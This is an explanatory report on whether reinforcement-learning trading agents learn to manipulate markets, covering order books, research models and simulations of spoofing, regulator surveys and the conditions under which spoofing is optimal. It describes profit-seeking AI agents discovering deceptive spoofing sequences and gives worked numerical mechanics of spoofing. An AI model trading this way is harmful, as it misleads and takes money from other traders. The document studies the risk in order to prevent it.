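# Algorithmic trading agents and market manipulation: whether a self-taught trading algorithm learns to manipulate markets, and how to prevent it

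## Order books, market manipulation and trading algorithms that learn

Market manipulation is trading, or placing orders, in a way that gives people a false idea of what an asset is worth or how much of it others want to buy or sell. A trading algorithm is a computer program that makes trading decisions automatically. Many follow rules written by a trader. Others are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer specifies a goal, usually profit, and the program learns how to trade by trial and error. Some manipulative strategies are profitable, so an RL program might learn one without anyone intending it to. How it could do so depends on how a modern exchange matches buyers and sellers.

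### The limit order book

Most stock and futures exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset, sorted by price. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 400 |
| Sell (best ask) | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy (best bid) | $10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 600 |

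The best bid is the highest price anyone in the book will pay, and the best ask is the lowest price anyone will accept. The gap between them, here one cent, is the spread. Every entry is a limit order, which waits at its stated price until somebody trades against it or its owner withdraws it. A trader who posts one hopes for a better price and accepts that the order may never trade. The chance that it trades within a given time is its fill probability.

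A market order trades immediately at the best price available. A market order to buy 250 shares takes all 200 at $10.01 and another 50 at $10.02, which raises the best ask to $10.02. Traders call this change price impact. The impact is permanent if the price stays at the new level, and temporary if new sellers soon offer shares at $10.01 again, so that only this buyer paid extra. Cancellations can also move the quotes. If the traders bidding for the 300 shares at the best bid cancel their orders, the best bid drops to $9.99 even though nobody has traded.

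Many traders watch the balance between the two best prices. The usual measure is volume imbalance:

imbalance = (bid volume − ask volume) / (bid volume + ask volume)

In the example it is (300 − 200) / 500 = 0.2. In their 2023 paper *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas call a book buy-heavy when the figure is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. An order to buy another 700 shares at $10.00 would raise the figure in the example to 800 / 1,200, or about 0.67, and change the book from neutral to buy-heavy before any shares were traded.

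Trading in real markets varies with this number. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, Cartea and colleagues found that market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy. Orders were smaller on average in the buy-heavy book (62 shares against 146), but the total bought per second was still nearly four times as high. Genuine good news would fill the bid side and bring in buyers at the same time, so this correlation alone doesn't establish that a fake order would attract as many buyers.

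### Market makers, and why honest traders cancel

A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. In the example it buys at $10.00, sells at $10.01 and keeps a cent per share. It can lose money if the price moves while it is holding shares between the two trades. If it has bought 5,000 shares and the price falls by ten cents, it has lost $500, which is the profit on 50,000 shares bought and sold. Cartea and colleagues therefore have the market maker in their model weigh expected wealth against a penalty for holding too much inventory.

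The same danger explains most cancellations. A bid at $10.00 is sensible while the share is worth about $10.00. Once the market maker's forecast falls to $9.97, the bid is too high, and the market maker has to cancel it before a faster trader accepts. *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, describes firms whose models continuously update their price predictions and whose orders change or disappear as the predictions move. Data from the latest second or microsecond had the most predictive value, so the predictions move a lot.

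In the Nasdaq figures, about seven new limit orders to buy Apple shares arrived each second in a neutral book. Market orders to sell, which fill them, arrived once every five or six seconds, and both types averaged a little over 100 shares. At those rates, only two or three per cent of the posted volume can trade. Traders have to cancel nearly all the rest, so a high cancellation rate is poor evidence of bad faith.

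### Forms of manipulation

Economists distinguish manipulation by false information, by real trades and by quotes, meaning orders in the book. Spoofing is a form of manipulation by quotes in which a trader places orders that mislead others about supply or demand, in order to trade on better terms on the other side. Suppose 100 of the 200 shares on offer at $10.01 belong to the trader who posted the 700-share bid. Other traders see more buy orders than sell orders, expect the price to rise and buy at $10.01. The trader sells the 100 shares and cancels the bid. Spoofing misleads traders who use volume imbalance to predict prices. Legal definitions vary, and the one in US commodities law depends on whether the trader intended to cancel the order before execution.

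Layering is spoofing with several orders stacked at successive prices, say at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98. It misleads traders who look at the depth of the whole book as well as the best quotes. Quote stuffing usually means flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations, which misleads or delays fast traders whose systems must process each message. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) follows earlier work on detection in using the term more narrowly, for a run of orders placed inside the spread to create the illusion of a bidding war.

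Other methods rely on real trades. In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys to push a price up and then sells at a profit, or does the reverse. Outside the research literature, the term usually also implies false publicity, but the buying alone can mislead people who mistake a rising price for a sign of good news about the asset and buy late.

Benchmark manipulation is trading in one market to move a reference price that determines the payout of the trader's other contracts. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays according to the closing price of a million shares. Raising the close by one cent is then worth $10,000, so the trader can come out ahead even after losing several thousand dollars on clumsy purchases in the last minute of the day. This misleads people who rely on the benchmark as a fair price, above all the other party to the contract.

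### How reinforcement learning trains a trader

Byrd's experimental agent is a convenient example because it is small. At each step it receives a state, which describes its situation in a few yes-or-no facts: whether it holds shares, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would reach its profit target. It then takes one action: buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell its holding, cancel its open orders, replace them with new ones, or do nothing. Its reward is the gain or loss in dollars when it closes a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the reward.

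Q-learning is a common way of doing this. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. After every step the program corrects the entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later money count for slightly less.

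Suppose posting a buy order costs one cent, its table entry is $0.50, and it leads to a state whose best action is worth $2.00. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the entry rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (−0.01 + 1.98 − 0.50), or about $0.65. The order earned nothing itself, but its entry rose because of the state it led to. Over many repetitions, this credit passes back along whole chains of actions. If the next state was valuable because other traders had reacted to the order, the entry includes that benefit too, but the table doesn't record the reason. Systems with too many states for a table use a neural network to estimate the same numbers.

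An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value, or Q-value, would never find out whether the others were better, so it needs some exploration. Byrd tried two methods. One takes a random action a fixed fraction of the time. The other, Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, so if two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time.

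Developers can train an agent offline, before it trades for real, in a simulator or on past data. They can also let it learn online, from its own live orders. An agent trained on replayed past data cannot discover that a large bid attracts buyers, because the recorded traders do not react to it. Byrd used an agent-based simulation, an artificial market in which many programmed traders interact through an order book, so that the other traders could respond to the agent.

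### Three different claims

The statement that a trading algorithm "learned to manipulate the market" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, a developer gave the agent spoofing as a single action that posts a deceptive order, and the agent learned when to use it. Cartea and colleagues mention an earlier model, from 2020, that includes spoofing as an explicit action, although it calculates the best strategy directly and involves no learning. Models like this can show when spoofing is profitable, but not whether a program would discover it without being given the action.

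A stronger claim is that an agent with only ordinary actions assembles them into a manipulative sequence. Byrd shows that the same eight steps can look like spoofing in one sequence but not in another. In the first, a trader buys shares, posts three bids just below the best price, sells the shares and then cancels the three bids. In the second, which does not look like spoofing, a trader posts a bid, cancels it, sells, posts two bids, buys and cancels both bids. A check that examines orders one at a time would treat the two traders alike.

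*AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, raises the same possibility. In one illustrative case, an agent trained to get good execution might discover that placing and quickly cancelling large orders on the opposite side of the book changes the chance that its own orders are filled. Cartea and colleagues stress that an algorithm behaving this way would have found the best strategy for its goal, so the behaviour would not be a malfunction caused by poor optimisation.

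How far this claim is from the weaker one depends on which actions the developer gives the agent. Byrd's agent has no action for spoofing itself, but it has one that cancels its open bids and reissues them near the current price, which is exactly what a spoofer needs to do when the market moves. The developer has supplied some parts of the manipulation, though not the whole strategy.

The claim that the agent intends to deceive would require evidence that it represents what other traders believe and acts to make those beliefs false. The table in Q-learning holds estimates of reward, not beliefs about other traders. The experiments on trading agents examine whether an agent uses a spoof button or assembles a spoof from ordinary actions, but they do not test for intent. Byrd accordingly writes of "inadvertent" spoofing. The distinction matters in practice because many US manipulation offences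 require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness.

### What trading firms actually use

Surveys of real firms are patchy and cover different questions. One of the most detailed, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, is now fairly old. The Dutch regulator AFM published it in 2023 after studying four major proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all of it was supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples, here to predict a price a moment ahead. Programmers had fixed in advance what the algorithm would do with the prediction. None of the firms used RL, though most thought it might become promising.

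AFM thought an RL trading algorithm would probably learn to manipulate if other algorithms could be manipulated and it profited from exploiting them. The first condition looked easy to meet, because order book imbalance was a standard input to the firms' price predictions and a deceptive order would directly affect those predictions.

The regulator's next survey, AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), received answers from 323 firms in the first half of 2025. Of the 36 proprietary traders among them, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. They applied it mainly to gathering information, tuning the parameters of trading algorithms, improving strategies and predicting prices. Thirteen firms reported using RL, or 29% of those using machine learning. That count includes fund managers and other licence holders, so it does not establish that an RL agent is sending orders to a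 Dutch exchange, but the 2023 finding of "none" is no longer a safe description of the sector.

A wider European survey, the European Securities and Markets Authority's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), found much less use of AI in trading. It collected 836 uses of AI from 728 firms, but only ten of those uses were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. The sample partly explains the difference, since a third of the firms had ten employees or fewer and only eight were Dutch. Chmiel (2026), in *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, adds that participation was voluntary and that the survey asked each firm for no more than three main uses.

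FMSB, drawing on discussions with its members, also describes cautious use of AI in trading. It reports that AI mostly supplies inputs such as price forecasts and liquidity estimates to larger conventional systems, and that humans supervise all of those systems. One of its illustrative cases uses RL for pricing and for deciding how to execute orders, with separate limits on price, size and position constraining the algorithm's trading.

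The newest figures come from a UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used AI agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% allowed conditional autonomy and 2% allowed broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to a *Financial Times* story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). According to the same story, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater refuse to let AI decide trades on its own.

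These answers depend heavily on what a firm counts as an AI agent. ESMA defines AI agents as large language models with access to tools, such as the ability to run code or place trades. An RL program that has learned to split up and time a large order falls outside that definition, so a firm could run one and still report no AI agents.

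## Why spoofing can be the most profitable sequence of ordinary orders

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, modelled an investor who weighs the extra revenue from spoofing against an expected fine. The larger the fine, the less the investor spoofed. The 2023 model from Cartea and colleagues has no fine and no action labelled as spoofing. In it, a market maker leaves its decisions to a learning algorithm, which chooses among individually harmless actions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the most profitable sequence of these actions is manipulative for at least some market makers. García Arenas, one of the 2023 authors, has since generalised the model and tightened the conditions in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Oxford.

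### States, actions and rewards

The algorithm acts in steps, which last half a second, one second or five seconds in the authors' estimates. At each step it observes whether the book is sell-heavy, neutral or buy-heavy, and how many units of the asset the market maker holds. Holdings can be negative, which means the market maker has sold units it doesn't own and must buy them back. Holdings are limited to five units in either direction, so there are eleven inventory levels. Combined with the three kinds of book, these make 33 states.

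The algorithm has seven actions:

| Action | What it does | Expected change in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Small buy | Limit order for one unit at the best bid | Fill probability × half the spread |
| Small sell | Limit order for one unit at the best ask | Fill probability × half the spread |
| Large buy | Limit order for many units at the best bid; at most one can trade | Same as a small buy |
| Large sell | Limit order for many units at the best ask; at most one can trade | Same as a small sell |
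| Market buy | Buys one unit at once | Minus half the spread |
| Market sell | Sells one unit at once | Minus half the spread |
| Nothing | | Zero |

In the model, each unit is worth the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. A market maker that buys at the bid therefore gains half the spread, and one that buys at the ask loses the same amount. Limit orders that haven't traded, including the small ones, leave the book before the next step.

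The reward at each step is

reward = change in wealth − α × (inventory after the step)²

Here α is the market maker's inventory aversion, not the learning rate in the Q-learning formula. With α = $0.00001, holding two units costs $0.00004 a step and holding four costs $0.00016, so the preferred inventory is zero. The algorithm maximises the sum of all future rewards, counting later ones slightly less.

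After a small order, the book moves between its three regimes at its usual rates. In the 2023 version, a large buy order always makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large sell order always makes it sell-heavy. The market maker has withdrawn the order by then, but Cartea and colleagues assume that other traders have reacted, after a short delay, by adding orders on the same side. The book is therefore still tilted after the large order is gone, which can benefit the market maker's next order.

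In this version, spoofing means placing a large buy order and then, at the next step, a sell limit order of either size, or the reverse. No single action counts as spoofing. But the large order is almost a ready-made decoy, because it lasts only one step and nearly all of it can never trade. The algorithm only has to learn when to place one on the side opposite the trade it wants to make, and what to do next.

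### Two steps in Amazon shares

The authors estimated fill probabilities from their April 2023 Nasdaq data. They imagined adding a one-unit order to the back of the queue at the best price, and checked whether it would have traded before the next step. For Amazon, with five-second steps, they found:

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order fills | 0.4155 | 0.4651 | 0.5669 |
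| Buy order fills | 0.5587 | 0.4570 | 0.4201 |

Suppose the market maker holds two shares and wants to sell, but the book is sell-heavy. If it posts a sell order, the chance of a fill is 0.4155. Over the next five seconds, the book stays sell-heavy with probability 0.35, becomes neutral with probability 0.41 and becomes buy-heavy with probability 0.24. A second sell order therefore has an average fill probability of

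0.35 × 0.4155 + 0.41 × 0.4651 + 0.24 × 0.5669 = 0.472

Suppose the market maker starts with a large buy order instead. One unit of that order trades with probability 0.5587, because sellers are plentiful. At the next step the book is buy-heavy, and a sell order fills with probability 0.5669. The average spread was about 1.2 cents, so each fill earns about 0.6 cents. The table compares these two routes with a third, in which it starts with a small buy order and the book changes by itself.

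| First order, then second | Expected fills | Expected earnings | Expected net sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, then sell | 0.888 | 0.53 cents | 0.89 shares |
| Small buy, then sell | 1.031 | 0.62 cents | −0.09 shares |
| Large buy, then sell | 1.126 | 0.68 cents | 0.01 shares |

The large buy order earns the most, but a small buy order earns more than half of the gain over selling twice. That part of the gain comes from ordinary market making, since buying is easier when many others want to sell. The false signal adds only the remaining 0.06 cents, by raising the chance of the later sale from 0.472 to 0.567.

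However, the market maker has to hold more shares for longer, which raises its inventory penalty over the two steps by about 6.8 × α compared with selling twice. The large buy order is therefore better if α is below roughly $0.0002. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the algorithm also takes later steps into account.

The last column of the table shows that the market maker has hardly reduced its holding, so in Amazon shares at this speed, the manipulation raises profit without helping the market maker get out of its position. In a slower book, manipulation can do both. At half-second steps, a sell order in Cisco shares fills with probability 0.0040 when the book is sell-heavy and 0.0198 when it is buy-heavy, and a buy-heavy book is still buy-heavy half a second later 83% of the time. A market maker that starts in a sell-heavy book and posts only sell orders can expect to sell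 0.014 shares in three steps and 0.020 in four. If it instead uses the first step to place a large buy order, it risks buying another share, but its expected net sales rise to 0.017 in three steps and 0.033 in four.

### What the theorem proves

The 2023 theorem requires fill probabilities to follow the pattern in the Amazon table, where sell orders fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and buy orders do the opposite. It also requires two other conditions.

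- **C1:** in a buy-heavy book, a buy order is less likely to fill than a sell order. For Amazon, 0.4201 is less than 0.5669.
- **C2:** in a sell-heavy book, a sell order is less likely to fill than a buy order. For Amazon, 0.4155 is less than 0.5587.

C2 is why a market maker with shares to sell starts with a buy order when the book is sell-heavy. C1 is why it switches to selling once the book is buy-heavy, instead of continuing to buy. For a market maker that needs to buy shares back, the two conditions swap roles.

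The proof first shows that the expected total of future rewards is never higher with a larger holding than with a smaller one. For a market maker with shares to sell, a small sell order is therefore always better than doing nothing or buying at the market price. As α rises, the best of the five remaining actions changes in a fixed order, from small buy to large buy, large sell, small sell and then market sell, though some may never be best at any α.

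As α shrinks towards zero, inventory stops mattering, and only the regime of the book distinguishes states. C2 then makes buying better than selling in a sell-heavy book, and C1 makes selling better than buying in a buy-heavy one. If the buy order is large, buying and then selling forms the manipulative sequence.

That condition turned out not to be enough. The 2023 proof relied on each of the five actions being best for some range of α. García Arenas acknowledges that some of these ranges may be empty, so that a small buy order might always beat a large one. This could happen if buy orders filled much more readily in a sell-heavy book than sell orders did in a buy-heavy one. A market maker that cared little about its inventory would then prefer to leave the book sell-heavy and keep buying. The thesis rules this out with condition C4, which requires those two fill probabilities to be close.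 It also adds condition C3, on how reliably a large order tilts the book.

If all these conditions hold and the algorithm finds the best policy, then for some range of α it will manipulate when it holds shares in a sell-heavy book or owes shares in a buy-heavy one. In a neutral book, the guarantee covers only one of the two positions, and which one depends on the stock and the length of the step. The theorem doesn't give the range of α or imply that every market maker will manipulate. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so manipulation may still occur in a book that fails one of them.

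### The test on Nasdaq data

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla at all three step lengths. C1 and C2 held in all 18 cases. The smallest proportional gap was for Microsoft at five seconds, where a sell order in a sell-heavy book filled with probability 0.5577 and a buy order with probability 0.6101. For Cisco at half a second, the buy order was five times as likely to fill as the sell order.

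C4 is harder to meet. The thesis reports one failure, Microsoft at half a second, but its table seems to reuse results from a slightly looser condition in the 2023 paper. Under the stricter condition, the published estimates give two more failures. For Apple at half a second, the gap between the two fill probabilities is 0.0193 and the limit is 0.0142. For Microsoft at one second, the gap is 0.0190 and the limit is 0.0157. The theorem would then cover 15 of the 18 cases, assuming that large orders always tilt the book.

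For this test, the researchers put estimated probabilities into inequalities and did not train a trading agent on Nasdaq data. To illustrate the resulting behaviour, they calculated the best policy with policy iteration, a method that repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, using full knowledge of the model's probabilities. They then simulated that policy 10,000 times for 50 steps each. With α = $0.0001 and no initial holding, a market maker trading alone completed an average of 25 manipulative sequences in Amazon shares at five-second steps, and 37 in Cisco shares at half-second steps. The market maker in the model manipulates routinely, not only in emergencies.

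### Inventory aversion and the spread

When a market maker that wants to sell places a large buy order, the order may trade and leave it with even more inventory. A market maker that strongly minds holding more inventory will sell at the market price instead, but one that minds less can accept the risk. The authors therefore conclude that tolerance of inventory makes manipulation more common.

Their simulations of a single market maker mostly agree. With α ten times lower, at $0.00001, the averages rise from about 25 sequences to 26 for Amazon and from 37 to 40 for Cisco. (The published table's columns appear to be out of order, because its repeated set-ups match only when the figures are regrouped by trader.) The more tolerant market maker manipulates more often in all 18 cases where both start with no inventory, but the results are mixed when they start with four units.

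The authors also derived a level of α above which manipulation is never the best policy. For a market maker holding q units, with q above zero, it is

[(p_buy − p_sell) × S/2 + S/m] / [p_sell × (2q − 1) + p_buy × (2q + 1)]

Here S is the average spread, p_buy and p_sell are the fill probabilities in the current regime, and m is the smallest probability that the book ordinarily moves from one regime to another. A similar formula covers negative inventory. For Amazon at five seconds, S is about $0.012 and m is 0.24. The highest value across all states is about $0.027, so any α above that rules out manipulation.

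In principle this makes α a safeguard as well as a risk setting, but $0.027 is more than twice the spread. By the paper's rule of thumb, α has to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or nobody would want to make markets. The formula therefore rules out manipulation only when α is so high that the market maker has in effect stopped making markets. Manipulation probably stops being profitable at a much lower α, as the two-step calculation for Amazon suggests, but the formula doesn't give that value.

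Every gain and loss of wealth in the model is a multiple of the spread, so halving the spread changes the best policy exactly as doubling α would, provided the fill probabilities stay the same. Cartea and colleagues prove that as the spread approaches zero, manipulation disappears for any fixed α. Market orders become almost free, so the trader has little reason to wait for a limit order to fill, and buying at the bid to sell at the ask earns almost nothing. Real spreads can't shrink that far. The average spread for Cisco and Intel was already about one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows. A smaller tick would also change the queues, and therefore the fill probabilities.

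### When the trader wants the large order to fill

Most descriptions of spoofing assume that the spoofer hopes the large order won't trade. One test of this assumption compared the total future reward a market maker can expect if its order trades with the total it can expect if the order doesn't. The market maker holds two units, posts a large buy order in a sell-heavy book, and acts optimally afterwards in both cases.

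For Amazon at five-second steps, the market maker was better off if the order traded at every α for which manipulation was the best policy. The purchase is half of a profitable round trip, and the tilted book helps complete the other half. For Cisco, the market maker was better off if the order traded only when α was low. At higher values where manipulation was still optimal, it was better off if the order did not trade. García Arenas repeats the calculation with half-second steps and describes the same switch as α rises.

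The 2023 paper called all of this spoofing. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) uses that term only when the market maker prefers no fill, and calls the other cases manipulation for a round-trip trade. Under this narrower definition, the Amazon example at five seconds is not spoofing, although the orders and the misleading signal are the same.

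People can disagree about whether this is manipulation. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes a similar strategy in an artificial order book. An agent keeps a buy order for 200 units one tick from the best bid and a sell order for 20 units on the other side. The larger order raises the imbalance and pushes up the price while the agent accumulates units. The agent makes a profit when it sells them all at the end. According to the paper, this is not manipulation like spoofing, because every order has a good chance of trading and often does.

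García Arenas anticipates this objection. In his model, at most one unit of a large order can trade, so a small order would earn the same amount at that step, and the extra size can only serve to tilt the book. This reply works in the model but depends on the one-unit limit. A real order for 200 shares can buy 200 shares, and its owner may want all of them. The other paper's argument also has a weakness, because an agent can be willing to buy every share it bids for and still profit mainly from the false impression the bid creates. Such a strategy looks much like a pump-and-dump using limit orders.

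### What the result depends on

**The algorithm has to find the best policy.** The authors assume it does, and point out that standard methods, including Q-learning, have proofs of convergence. The Q-learning proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state while the environment stays the same. Experimenting in a live market is expensive, as the authors acknowledge, so firms would do much of the training offline on replayed data, which would hide the benefit of the tilt. The theorem shows which policy earns the highest reward, but not how long a particular program would take to learn it.

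**A large order has to tilt the book.** The first version of the model assumed that it always does. A relaxed version in the same paper, which the thesis builds into the main model, lets the order fail with probability κ. The guarantee still holds if the large order makes the desired regime more likely than usual and both of the others less likely. For most of the stocks, the upper limit on κ is between 0.2 and 0.5, so in some of them a large order needs to work only about half the time. For Cisco and Intel the limit is between 0.04 and 0.2, so the order has to work at least 80% of the time, and in some cases 96%. Their books seldom swing from one extreme to the other unaided, so even a small chance of ending up in the wrong regime is higher than usual.

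This condition is demanding. For Amazon at five seconds, it requires a large order to succeed more than 52% of the time, but an Amazon book that was genuinely buy-heavy was still buy-heavy five seconds later only 32% of the time. For Cisco, the figures are 84% and 54%. The theorem therefore requires a fake imbalance to persist more often than a real one. A manipulator has the advantage that it can leave its order in place until just before its next move, but after that the imbalance has to come from orders that others have added.

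If the fake imbalance persisted only as well as a real one, the later sale in the Amazon example would fill with probability 0.484, compared with 0.472 after a small buy order and 0.567 in the model. Most of the false signal's value would be gone. Much more would remain for Cisco shares at half-second steps, where the sale would fill with probability 0.017, compared with 0.005 after a small buy order. Although the formal guarantee is weaker for Cisco, a deceptive order may benefit the trader more there because the order book changes so slowly.

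Evidence from cryptocurrency markets also suggests that large orders often fail to mislead. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a model to predict price movements from the size and position of new limit orders. Applied to orders from four days in December 2024, the model indicated that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The 31% figure isn't an estimate of 1 − κ, because it concerns prices and not the regime of the book. They also found that an order's distance from the best price was important, which a measure of imbalance based only on the two best prices ignores.

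**The result depends on other traders responding to a fake imbalance as they do to a real one.** The model assumes that they do, although part of the response to a real imbalance may be a response to genuine news. In the Amazon example, the large order beats a small one only if the later sale fills with a probability above 0.472. A fake imbalance with half the effect of a real one would still be worth posting, but the benefit would be half as large.

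**In the model, only one unit can trade.** The authors defend this by noting that few market orders to sell arrive once the book is buy-heavy. But the model bases the large buy order's fill probability on the sell-heavy book in which it was placed, when sellers were plentiful. With the buy-heavy book's fill probability, the large buy order in the Amazon example would earn 0.59 cents over two steps instead of 0.68. That is still more than selling twice would earn, but no longer more than a small buy order followed by a sale.

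The size of the spoofing order also matters. Amazon's queues averaged 532 shares at the bid and 572 at the ask, so a trader would have to add over 600 shares to make an average book buy-heavy, and more if it started out sell-heavy. About 1,150 shares traded in an average five seconds, so a good part of such an order could trade. García Arenas ran simulations in which two units could fill, and the best policy still included manipulation, but two units is a mild test for an order of several hundred shares. Manipulation also appeared in his other variations, which gave the market maker a deadline, a price that drifted upwards, or three price levels on each side.

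In the model, the price moves up or down at random, regardless of the imbalance. The authors argue that including a reaction to the imbalance would make manipulation more common, because a fake bid that raised the price would add to the profit on a round trip. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) lets imbalance affect the price and finds that whether a book allows spoofing depends on the initial imbalance, how much a new order changes it, the price impact and the cost of trading.

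The model could also overstate the profit from manipulation, though. In a real sell-heavy book, a buy order is likely to fill just before the price falls. In the model, the market maker earns half the spread on that fill and keeps it, whereas an actual market maker could lose that amount and more within seconds. Because the large buy order gains much of its advantage when the book is sell-heavy, omitting this loss could make manipulation look considerably more profitable than it is.

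**Other traders don't adapt.** The fill probabilities in the main model are fixed, however often the market maker exploits them. Real traders who kept losing money to false imbalances would rely less on imbalance. Fill probabilities would then differ less between regimes, making manipulation less profitable. García Arenas accepts that such adjustments may or may not settle into an equilibrium, but replies that a regulator can measure the probabilities again and recheck the conditions at any time. That is a fair defence of the test, but a pass applies only to the market of April 2023, when the data were collected. The authors also studied a second market maker with its own learning algorithm, and found that the two could learn to coordinate.

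**The definition describes a sequence of orders, not the trader's intention.** The thesis narrows it slightly by requiring the large order to be on the opposite side from the one that would reduce the market maker's inventory. Comparing the rewards with and without a fill adds a kind of preference, but only about which outcome would be more profitable. Honest traders can also match the definition. A pension fund, for example, might post a large bid, cancel it on hearing bad news and then offer shares for sale. The sequence and size of its orders would not distinguish it from a manipulator.

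## Experiments in which a profit-seeking agent learned to spoof

The theorem from Cartea and colleagues identifies the most profitable policy if other traders respond to a large order in a particular way. It does not establish whether traders do respond that way, or whether a program would find the policy by trial and error. Agent-based simulations can address both questions, because the rules that the other traders follow determine how they respond to an order.

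### Why some simulated traders can be misled

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) built a market for a single asset whose underlying value fluctuates around a long-run average. Either 28 or 65 background traders arrive at random times. Each has a noisy estimate of the asset's value and private reasons to buy or sell, and each order is for one unit.

The traders use two kinds of strategy. Zero-intelligence traders add a random profit margin to their own valuation and learn nothing from the order book. The others use heuristic belief learning. They study recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price will trade, then choose the price with the highest expected gain. For a buyer considering a price p, the estimate is

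chance of trading = (T + A) / (T + A + R)

Here T is the number of recent bids at or below p that traded, A is the number of offers to sell at or below p, and R is the number of rejected bids at or above p. A bid that has waited long enough without trading counts as rejected. If higher bids have failed, the trader infers that a lower one will probably fail too.

Suppose T + A is 6 and R is 2, so the estimate is 75%. A spoofer then posts a bid for 200 units just above p and leaves it there. Once those units count as rejected, the estimate falls to 6/208, or about 3%, so the buyer bids above the fake order. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this mechanism in a later version of the same market.

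The spoofer in the 2017 experiment followed a script. It kept a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and moved it whenever the best bid changed. The order was much larger than the rest of the book, which held an average of 12 units on each side in markets with 28 traders and 30 units in markets with 65. The spoofer could react instantly, so nobody traded with the fake order.

Wang and Wellman ran each market 20,000 times with the spoofer and 20,000 times without it, keeping the arrivals and valuations identical. Spoofing raised prices in every setting where some traders learned from the order book, but had no effect when all the traders were zero-intelligence. A longer study with the same main title, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), reports that traders who learned from the book lost a combined average of 184 price units in the smaller markets and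 238 in the larger ones. The zero-intelligence traders gained 19 and 40 respectively, because some of them sold to buyers who overpaid.

Spoofing added little to the manipulator's own profit. Wang and Wellman scripted a trader that bought a unit below the long-run average value, waited, and sold it above that value. In the smaller markets, it earned an average of 201.8 without spoofing and 206.1 when it spoofed while waiting. In the larger markets, it earned 46.3 and 50.5. Buying low and selling high therefore accounted for more than 90% of the profit in both cases. An agent learning by trial and error would have to detect the small gain from spoofing in very noisy results.

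The researchers also let the background traders respond to the spoofer. They searched for equilibria in which no trader could gain by switching to another of eleven strategies, seven that ignored the order book and four that learned from it. Fewer traders learned from the book than when there was no spoofer, but in most settings some still did. Because the traders adapted, there was less opportunity for spoofing, but some remained, at least when spoofing did limited damage.

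### Manipulation as a ready-made action

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes an earlier model in which manipulation is one of the actions the agent can choose. The agent is a trader that wants to accumulate two kinds of futures contract in a rising market. The possible portfolios form a small grid, and buying or selling a contract moves the trader one cell. An obstacle in one cell represents a contract that is hard to buy because few people are selling.

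The trader can make four honest moves, make a manipulative version of each, or do nothing. A manipulative move can shift the obstacle out of the way. Both the manipulation and its effect on the market were therefore built into the experiment.

The agent lost 1 point for most moves and gained 1 for reaching the target portfolio. When manipulation carried no larger penalty than honest trading, it was one of the best actions in most positions, often tied with an honest move. From one position, the agent could reach the target in two steps by spoofing, compared with four by trading honestly. Raising the penalty for manipulative moves to as much as 4.53 points, to represent a fine, left only honest moves optimal. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well, since it was still optimal in some positions when it had only a 10% chance of shifting the obstacle.

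The word "learning" in the title of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' paper is a little misleading. They used value iteration, which calculates the best policy from complete knowledge of the rewards and the effects of each action, so their trader never had to discover that spoofing worked.

### Byrd's market and learning agent

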